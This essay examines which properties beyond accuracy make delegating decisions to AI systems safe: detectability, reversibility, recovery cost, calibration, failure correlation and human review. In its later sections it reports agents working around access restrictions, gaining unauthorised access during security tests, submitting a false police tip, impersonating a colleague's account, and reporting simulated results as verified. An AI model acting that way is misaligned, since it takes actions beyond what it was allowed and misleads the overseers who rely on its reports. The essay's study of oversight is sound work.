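# Which properties beyond accuracy make a decision safe to hand to an AI system

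## Handing over a decision, and what an accuracy figure leaves out

Delegating a decision to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means letting the system's output take effect unless someone intervenes. A bank does this when its software blocks a card payment. A shop does it when an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to act, refunds a customer without asking staff. Before delegating a decision, people usually look at the system's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is right. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks on which developers score AI systems, mostly report a figure of this kind.

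Accuracy measures how often a system makes errors, but how much those errors matter depends on whether anyone notices in time, whether anyone can undo the action, what the repair costs, whether the system signalled doubt, and whether errors come singly or together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random, and that a formatting slip lowers the score as much as a deleted file does. In their view, unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant but not in a system that acts autonomously.

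A decision is a choice between possible actions in a particular case, such as paying an insurance claim or refusing it. An error is an output that differs from the right one for that case, judged by a standard independent of the system, such as the terms of the policy. A bad outcome is not always an error, since a lender may approve a sound application and lose the money anyway because the borrower falls ill. The error rate is 1 minus accuracy, so a system with 98% accuracy has an error rate of 0.02. Both figures are measured on a particular set of cases and may change when the cases do.

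### Degrees of delegation

There are several arrangements between a machine that merely offers advice and one that acts with nobody watching. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the classic account. They distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the choice of action they used a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides and acts on its own, ignoring the human. Four degrees are enough for most purposes:

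- The system advises, and a person decides and acts.
- The system acts after approval.
- The system acts unless stopped.
- The system acts alone, and people learn of the action afterwards, if at all.

Under the advice and approval arrangements, nothing happens until a person acts. Delegation begins when the system acts unless someone stops it, because not objecting then counts as consent. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a manager who approves every request without reading it has effectively delegated the decision.

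Users of AI agents move along this scale as they gain experience. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure what share of the errors these users caught.

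Some evidence points to less delegation. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect a different mix of respondents.

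The degree of delegation can also vary within a single piece of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). There may therefore be no single answer to how much has been delegated to a given system.

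In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers decide how far up the scale to go by first considering the effects on the human operator, including workload and complacency. As secondary criteria, they listed the automation's reliability and, separately, the harm its decisions and actions could cause.

Laypeople may not use the same criteria when deciding what to delegate. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people in the United States how far they would hand over each of 100 tasks, on a scale from "human only" to "AI only". Respondents did not, on average, prefer full automation for any task. They were also asked how likely each task was to fail and what impact a failure would have. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, neither answer correlated significantly with willingness to delegate, but trust in the machine did. This is weak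 evidence, because each version of the survey had only about five respondents per task and they agreed little with one another. Still, it is a reason to work out the consequences of failure explicitly.

### The expected cost of a decision

A short formula is enough for a first calculation. Let *p* be the error rate and *d* the chance that someone catches an error in time to prevent the harm. *R* is the cost of repairing a caught error, *H* the harm of an uncaught one, and *c* the cost of checking, which falls on every decision whether right or wrong. Then:

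expected cost per decision = *p* × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *H*] + *c*

The term in square brackets is the average loss per error, since an error leads to a loss of *R* with probability *d* and *H* otherwise. Multiplying it by *p* gives the average loss per decision. The unit can be money or anything else into which one can honestly convert money, time and harm. The formula is less useful where no such conversion exists, as with a death.

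Suppose a repair costs 10, an uncaught error causes harm of 1,000, and checking costs the same for two systems. System A errs in 2% of cases, and people catch 20% of its errors. System B errs in 10% of cases, and people catch 95% of its errors.

| Per 1,000 decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught in time | 4 | 95 |
| Errors not caught | 16 | 5 |
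| Cost of repairs | 40 | 950 |
| Harm from uncaught errors | 16,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per decision, before checking | 16.04 | 5.95 |

System B is wrong five times as often as System A but costs just over a third as much. Nearly all of System A's cost comes from the 16 errors that nobody catches.

The numbers are invented, and large enough changes to them would change the ranking. The two systems would tie if people caught about 71% of System A's errors instead of 20%, or if its accuracy rose from 98% to about 99.3%. System A would be cheaper if an uncaught error did less than about 83 in harm, or if a repair cost more than about 121. Low-stakes work therefore favours the more accurate system, even when its errors are hard to spot.

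Assuming equal checking costs favors System B, since catching 95% of errors usually takes more work than catching 20%. System B stays ahead as long as checking it costs at most about 10 more per decision than checking System A. A person deciding the same cases would also have error and detection rates, and the fair comparison is with those rates rather than with perfection.

### Where the five properties enter

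Error detectability, which determines *d*, is the likelihood that someone able to act will notice a wrong decision before it causes harm.

An action is reversible if those responsible for it can restore the previous state. The cost of recovery is everything it takes to correct a wrong decision, in money, time and harm, whoever bears it. Together they determine *R* and *H*. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, the error is easy to correct even when discovered late, and *H* may not be much larger than *R*. If the folder has no backup, *H* is the value of everything in it, and the only easy way to avoid that loss is to catch the error before the deletion.

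A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration lets people estimate *p* for each case instead of using one average. For example, System B's 10% error rate could be the average of two equally large groups of cases, one with an error rate of 1% and the other with 19%. At System B's average cost of 59.5 per error, the expected cost of a decision would be about 0.60 in the easy group and 11.30 in the hard group. If a person can settle any case at an all-in cost of 5, only the hard group is worth passing to that person, and doing so lowers the average cost per decision from 5.95 to about 2.80. This works only if the system's stated confidence differs between the two groups.

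Failure correlation is the tendency of errors to occur together. It can change the spread of losses without changing the average cost. System B lets through five errors per 1,000 decisions. If the errors are independent, almost every batch of 1,000 decisions will contain a dozen or fewer. The average would be the same if 199 batches out of 200 contained none and the remaining batch contained 1,000, but a firm that can absorb a loss of 5,000 per batch may not survive a single loss of a million. Correlation between a system's errors and its checker's errors has a more direct effect, because it lowers *d*.

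*H* has a similar problem because it averages very unequal harms. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign and some are catastrophic. An organisation that estimates *H* from a few quiet months will probably set it too low. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still score well on average.

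### Why the quantities move together

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a reason to doubt that improving one variable in the formula leaves the others unchanged. Their model has nearly the same parts: an AI success rate, a chance of detecting errors, costs for checking and for redoing the work, and a loss from failure. If the redone work always succeeds, the model reduces to the formula above, with *H* as the loss from failure plus the benefit forgone.

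The paper adds a worker who chooses how hard to check. More effort makes detection more likely, but each increase helps less and burdens the worker more than the last. The worker decides how much effort to make by weighing personal burdens and benefits, which may differ from the institution's. In the paper's main numerical example, the institution loses twice as much from a failure as the worker does.

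A small difference in how well a worker spots errors can then switch the worker's best choice from checking the output to accepting it unchecked. A better AI system can even make some workers' output less valuable to the institution, because it makes skipping the check rational. These results describe an idealised worker and don't establish how large the effect is in real offices. For example, suppose a new version of System B halves the error rate to 5%, but reviewers relax and catch 80% of errors instead of 95%. The cost per decision rises from 5.95 to 10.40.

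Agents raise a further difficulty, because their actions build on one another and an early mistake can spoil later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a model for this. Let *a* be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *r* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Then:

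expected cost per action = *r* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + β*a*)

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the harm per action (*h*) is greater than the review cost (*r*), and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread and *h* is below *r*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*) / (2β*h*), as long as this is less than 1. In the paper's low-stakes example, where *h* is a third of *r*, the best share is 78%. The model is conceptual, and nobody has estimated β from data.

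The model connects the two-system example to the degrees of delegation. Suppose the harm per unreviewed action is 16.04 for System A and 5.95 for System B, the review cost is 10, and errors do not spread. Under the model, a person should then review everything System A does, even though it is 98% accurate, and nothing System B does. If errors spread moderately (β = 0.5), a person should also review about a third of System B's actions.

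Many organisations cannot assign values to these letters. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Without a record of the actions, any value for *d* is a guess. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* describes a wider gap among 1,754 business and government leaders: 41% said that agents could make or approve material business decisions, and 6% said that they had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. Industry surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

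### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that accuracy must be weighed alongside something else goes back at least to 2016, when the data scientist Vasant Dhar, in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, proposed sorting decision problems by their predictability and their cost per error. He called the plot of one against the other the Decision Automation Map. The NYU Center for Data Science summarised the rule: "A higher cost per error requires a higher level of predictability for automation." *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes the result as an upward-sloping frontier between tasks that suit automation and tasks that need human oversight. Spam filtering, where mistakes do little harm, was automated long ago. Mistakes in driving can do much more harm, so even modest inaccuracy can rule out full automation.

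Dhar's two measures correspond roughly to *p* and to the square bracket in the formula. Which system looks better on the map depends on what one counts as the cost per error. If it is the harm of an uncaught error, Systems A and B sit at the same height, 1,000, and System A is preferable because it is more predictable. If it is the average cost after detection and repair, System A comes to 802 and System B to 59.5, and System B is preferable. The map can account for detectability and reversibility, but only if the cost figure already includes them.

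*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates these considerations in a list of eleven task characteristics that bear on delegation. One is criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure. Another is verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome, which is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. A third is reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Sending an email to an outside party is irreversible, unlike drafting one.

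In their framework, these characteristics affect which permissions an agent receives and how the system handles failures. An agent may hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are low in criticality and easy to reverse, but high-stakes work calls for permission limited to the task at hand and, where appropriate, human approval. The system may automatically reassign a reversible sub-task that fails, but if an irreversible and critical task fails, it should stop immediately or refer the task to a human. If a task is too hard to verify, the system should split it until the available checks can handle each part. The paper also warns that relying on too narrow a range of agents makes failures more correlated.

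The framework is a design proposal, and its characteristics have no common scale. It does not settle how much accuracy to give up for an action that is easier to undo, a trade-off that can at least be expressed in numbers with the expected-cost formula. Verifiability is also not quite the same as *d*, because it concerns how hard a check would be if someone made one. A wrong payment may be very easy to verify and still go unnoticed until the money has left the account.

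## Whether a wrong decision shows itself in time

For anyone to catch an error in time, the error must leave a sign, such as an error message, a customer's complaint or a total that cannot be right. Someone able to act must see the sign and recognise what it means. They must also do so within the detection window, which is the time between the wrong decision and the point after which noticing it no longer prevents the harm. Error detectability, the *d* of the expected-cost formula, requires all three, so one can write it as a product:

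*d* = *s* × *v* × *t*

Here *s* is the share of errors that leave a sign, *v* is the share of those errors recognised by someone able to act, and *t* is the share of those recognised errors that the person recognises in time.

System A in the earlier example had a *d* of 20%. This could happen if 80% of errors showed signs, reviewers recognised half of those signs, and half of those were recognised in time. If the reviewers became fast enough to bring *t* to 100%, *d* would rise only to 40%. To reach the 71% at which System A costs the same as System B, they would also have to recognise almost nine in ten signs. Better reviewing could not raise *d* above 80%, because a fifth of the errors show no sign.

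The detection window depends as much on the arrangements around a decision as on the AI system. Suppose a bank can recall a payment for 24 hours, and its staff reconcile the accounts once a week. If wrong payments occur evenly through the week, only one in seven is reviewed while it can still be recalled. *d* is then about 14%, even if the review finds every wrong payment.

### Explanations, logs and checks

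Explainability is how well people can understand why a system produced an output. An explanation may help a reviewer spot a mistake, but a wrong output can come with a convincing explanation, and some errors, such as an invoice for minus 40 chairs, are obvious without one. Transparency is the availability of information about a system and its actions. A complete log of an agent's actions provides transparency, but it raises *d* only if someone reads it in time. Verifiability is how easily someone can deliberately check an output. It lowers the checking cost *c*, but someone still has to run the check.

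An invalid step in a machine-checked proof is almost certain to be caught during the work, because a proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the log of an agent that had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. The agent's first version applied one step in the wrong direction. The proof checker, Coq, rejected it at once and reported the line and the two expressions that failed to match. The agent's second version passed. However, the check does not establish whether the theorem is the one the person wanted proved.

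If a system forecasts a 70% chance that a product will sell out, neither outcome shows that the forecast was wrong. Only a long record of forecasts can show that, and it comes too late to help with decisions based on the early ones.

An employer who hires a poor candidate on a system's recommendation will probably find out within months. If the system rejects a good candidate, that person works somewhere else, and the employer can't see how well they would have done the job. Similarly, a lender can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

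Hidden errors also make a system look more accurate than it is. An employer who never discovers half of a screening system's errors will record an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. Because only detected errors are recorded, the employer's estimate of *p* in the expected-cost formula will be too low and the estimate of *d* too high.

### Loud and quiet failures

A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error message, while a quiet one looks like a normal result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much this difference matters to AI agents by breaking their tools. The agents were given 24 tasks from a benchmark with simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading interface. In each trial, Kraishan's software either left the tools alone or introduced a single fault. Three kinds of fault were loud: a tool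 timed out, disappeared, or rejected a call because of an unknown parameter. In the quiet kind, the call succeeded but the software altered the answer, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the fault never occurred. A language model read each relevant tool result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

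If agents voice a concern about 26.8% of results regardless of quality, then they really spotted only (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the wrong values, and about 88% of the explicit errors. Their concerns would also be a poor alarm where silent errors are rare. If 10 in 1,000 results were silently wrong, an agent with these rates would voice a concern about roughly 6 of them and about 265 of the 990 sound results, so only about 2% of its concerns would point to a real error.

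Agents detected the three kinds of loud fault at rates within a percentage point of one another, although the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content a tool returns. To spot a wrong value, an agent must compare it with something else, for example by noticing that a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank. Instructing two of the models to check every result did not improve their detection of quiet failures, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

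Quiet faults did little damage to the simulated environments. Agents with a quiet fault reached the same final state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs matched each other in 63.3%. Kraishan points out that this is less reassuring than it looks, because a wrong value that an agent only reads changes its report to the user but not the environment.

The six models were reasoning and standard versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and Qwen3. None was among the strongest available in October 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to leading models. The measure also counts an error as missed if the agent noticed it but wrote nothing about it. The gap between loud and quiet failures is large enough to hold despite both limitations, at least for these models.

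### Signs that nobody acts on

People can also miss quiet failures, or notice them and say nothing. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12% and mixed in the remaining 9%.

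In one recurring pattern, the system gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In another, the system answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, plausibly enough that neither side mentioned the mismatch. Most commonly, the user just left. Some of these users may have noticed the error and said nothing, so the 79% may overstate the share of failures that users missed. The figure also depends on the length of the conversation. In most of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%.

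An error that a user notices but doesn't report is effectively undetected for the company that runs the service. A monitoring system that relied on complaints and corrections would have caught only the visible 12%. This is why the definition of detectability refers to someone *able to act*. A customer who notices a wrong answer and says nothing can protect themselves but cannot stop the same error from reaching the next customer.

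When agents work through long tasks, the signs of an error often accumulate in their own records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although two of its earlier observations had shown what was wrong.

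They then examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. An agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In another 41, an agent had received the evidence but none mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifying agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one.

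Errors also occurred early, typically about a fifth of the way through a run in cases where the researchers could compare positions. Evidence that turned up soon afterwards would have left plenty of time to correct them.

These figures cannot be used to estimate *d*, because the sample consists of failed runs and leaves out every run in which agents noticed an error and corrected it. A language model also did the labelling, and the researchers had no human labels of the same kind to check it against. The study does establish fairly well that signs of an error were often present but neglected. By the model's assessment, an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, although nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge.

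### Agents checking their own work

An agent that tests its own output could in principle reveal a mistake and notice it in time. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal, using a benchmark of 89 tasks with three runs per task. For each run, they identified when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment, and scored it with the benchmark's official test. They could then compare the results of the agent's own checks with the official score.

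The agents checked their work in more than 99% of cases without being told to. When a check indicated an error, there was one about 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and passing a check was weak evidence that a solution was right, since only about 52% of the solutions that passed were. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, so a wrong first solution had less than a one-in-three chance of being both detected and repaired.

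Repair matters here because detection protects nobody unless something follows from it. An agent that finds an error and cannot fix it may still be useful if it stops and reports the problem. If it hands over the result as finished, the person receiving it is no better off than if the agent had missed the error. (How much a repair costs, and who pays, is a separate question.)

### Whether better models will catch their own errors

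In Luo and colleagues' results, the stronger models' checks exposed a smaller share of their own wrong solutions than the weaker models' checks did. The stronger models were far better at repairing the errors they detected, and they finished many more tasks correctly, which gives some support to the objection that more capable models will find their own mistakes. The table shows four of the ten agents. Its last column is the share of first solutions that were wrong, multiplied by the share of those wrong solutions that the checks failed to expose.

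| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right at the end | Undetected wrong first solutions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% | 21 |

GPT-5.5 produced a correct first solution four times as often as the small Qwen model, but its checks let through almost as many wrong ones. Across all ten agents, the figure stays between about 21 and 30 per 100, with no clear decline as the models improve. This is probably because better models stop making the obvious errors first, leaving ones that are harder to spot. The figure covers only the first round of checks. Judging by the final scores, the stronger agents later corrected some of the errors that round missed.

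More recent models did no better on a harder test of noticing errors. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in 2 to 10 stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both much stronger than the models in Kraishan's experiment. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents weren't told the results. Pooled across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of complete features worked at the end.

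In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The figure was 95.2% for Opus 5.5, which passed 84% of first stages, and 96.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 52%. How well a model did the work was thus almost unrelated to whether it noticed earlier errors. Agents repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed, so the main obstacle was again detection. Language models assigned these labels, and a human reviewer who labelled a sample of 60 without seeing their answers agreed on 56.

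The agents' own tests gave little warning of errors. When a stage ended with the agent's tests passing, the hidden tests for the new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. For Opus 5.5, the rate was 68.6% when its last test had passed and 68.1% when it had failed, so the result of that test barely helped predict whether the hidden tests would pass. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem. It had checked by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

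Many of the self-tests covered every requirement and still missed the error. An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same misreading into both the code and the test, and the code will then pass. Coq avoids this problem because the agent does not write its rules. The hidden tests in this study were similarly independent, since the researchers had validated them against code that human developers wrote.

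Nobody asked the agents to re-examine earlier stages. An explicit request might have helped, although the instruction in Kraishan's experiment did not. In that experiment, reasoning models treated faulty results as problems less often than their standard counterparts did, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often and recovered equally often. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment compared just three pairs of models and one pair accounted for much of the effect.

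Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures were still invisible. That high share tells us little, because users have no chance to object when the exchange ends after one reply.

Training may narrow the gap. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger one take over to check and repair it, then trained the smaller model on the stronger one's part of the work. Success on the benchmark rose by 10 to 17 percentage points across three models. Part of the gain came from better first solutions, and the rest from what the models did afterwards. So developers can improve self-checking beyond current rates.

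Current evidence suggests that better models lower *p* much more reliably than they raise *d*. Lowering *p* can be enough, as in the earlier example where System A caught up with System B by becoming more accurate, with no improvement in detection. But an agent's own report that its work passed every test is a poor reason to stop external checks.

### Errors found too late

Even when a failure is obvious and the right person hears of it, they may hear too late to prevent the harm. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database and then reported the deletion. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, contrast this with a journalist's long and disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. The journalist could end the conversation at any point, whereas the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

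An analysis of 695 publicly documented incidents concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent as well as on the model. The important variable is how much the agent completes before a person is next involved. If an agent reports only once, at the end of a six-hour task, people will discover too late any error that had to be corrected before the task ended. The collection cannot show how common late detection is, because it contains only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and made public.

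Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. For example, Claude submitted a form it should have left alone and worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

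One case shows how long a wrong action can stay hidden. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October, 81 days later.

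The police then found the tip in their website's records, where it had been labeled as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Signs of the error had therefore been in those records from the first day, and Anthropic had its own means of finding out what its model had done, but for weeks nobody connected the two. A false tip probably needs to be caught before an officer starts to follow it up, which could happen within days. The spam label prevented any follow-up in this case, but it didn't alert anyone to the agent's mistake.

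Most of the behaviour in the report was what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Persistence can make a failure harder to notice. If an agent stops at a restriction, its user will notice the unfinished task, but if it works around the restriction, the user receives a finished task and the only trace of the problem may be deep in a log.

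Full logs make it possible to discover a wrong decision later, but somebody has to search them, and searches miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which staff found only in August while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

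A search months after the event can establish what happened and let a company warn those affected, but it cannot raise *d* for harms whose window for correction has already closed. Besides searching faster, Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This keeps an agent under evaluation from submitting a form to a real website.

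## Whether a person watching catches the errors

Organisations that worry about quiet failures usually put a person in charge of checking the system's decisions. The argument that this makes delegation safe has four premises:

1. The reviewer looks at the decision.
2. The reviewer can tell whether it is right.
3. The reviewer has time to do so before the harm occurs.
4. The reviewer is willing to overrule the system.

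The reviewer stops an error if all four premises hold, but the error gets through if any one fails, so review can be weak even when each premise usually holds. If each premise independently held 90% of the time, the reviewer would stop only about 66% of errors.

### Whether the reviewer looks

Doubts about human monitoring are much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits who consider the operator unreliable automate as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that were too hard to automate, including watching the automatic system in case it goes wrong.

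Vigilance experiments suggest that people are bad at paying attention to something that rarely changes. Bainbridge, drawing on work from 1950, put the limit at about half an hour of effective visual attention, even for a highly motivated person. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, since they can copy a number without taking it in.

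*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

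Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on whether people check the actions they are asked to approve. Anthropic has an interest in the result. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, and the paper announced that software would check the actions instead on individual and team plans. The experiment had 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught just 6 that it would have allowed.

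The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, whose rate may be higher. The rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which low stakes don't explain. Fatigue or habit might explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

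According to Bainbridge, operators do not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Part of the reason is that such a system rarely makes errors, so most checks find nothing wrong.

Suppose a suspicious detail, such as an unfamiliar supplier on an invoice, appears in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. With the costs used earlier, an uncaught error does 1,000 in harm and a repair costs 10, so catching an error saves 990. The table shows how much it is worth spending to follow up one suspicious output.

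| System's error rate | Suspicious outputs that are wrong | Most a follow-up is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 466 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 74 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |

The suspicious detail is equally good evidence in all three rows. But if a follow-up costs 20, a sensible reviewer of the most accurate system will ignore the detail and miss the errors it could have exposed. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, too, a better AI system can make it rational for a worker to stop checking.

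Rare errors also give reviewers little practice. Bainbridge argued that people learn to handle unusual situations only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it works, and that their existing skills may fade. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the largest investment in operator training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at three fields and concluded that the problems had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

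Greater accuracy can reduce the number of uncaught errors even if people catch a smaller share of them. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and detection falls from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors drop from 40 to 8 per 1,000 decisions. The risk of an increase is greatest where review used to work very well. If System B from the earlier example became as accurate as System A, but its reviewers relaxed and caught only 20% of errors, uncaught errors would rise from 5 to 16 per 1,000. Reviewers would have to catch 75% of errors to keep the number at 5.

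### Whether the reviewer can tell right from wrong

Organisations often install automatic systems because the systems make better decisions than staff do. Bainbridge pointed out that a person who then has to check those decisions has an impossible task. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the person should reject one. At best, the person can judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall.

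In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, the physician saw the answer given by CORA, an assistant built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages CORA cited. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can also be used to work out what happened when CORA was wrong.

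| | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician right at first | 473 | 467 |
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 171 | 110 |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 48 | 31 |
| CORA wrong, physician wrong at first | 44 | 0 |

CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, or about 34%. More of the other 61 errors resulted from lack of knowledge than from deference. The physicians had not known the right answer in 44 of them, and had chosen it but then given it up in 17.

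Review in a clinic could go better than this because a practising doctor can look things up, which these physicians were not allowed to do. It could also go worse, because the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, and a busy reviewer may never form an independent opinion.

How hard it is to catch errors also depends on the work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. When checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it, a reviewer without that expertise adds little.

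### Whether the reviewer has time

Someone who has not been doing a task needs time to understand its current state. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and advised against building the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

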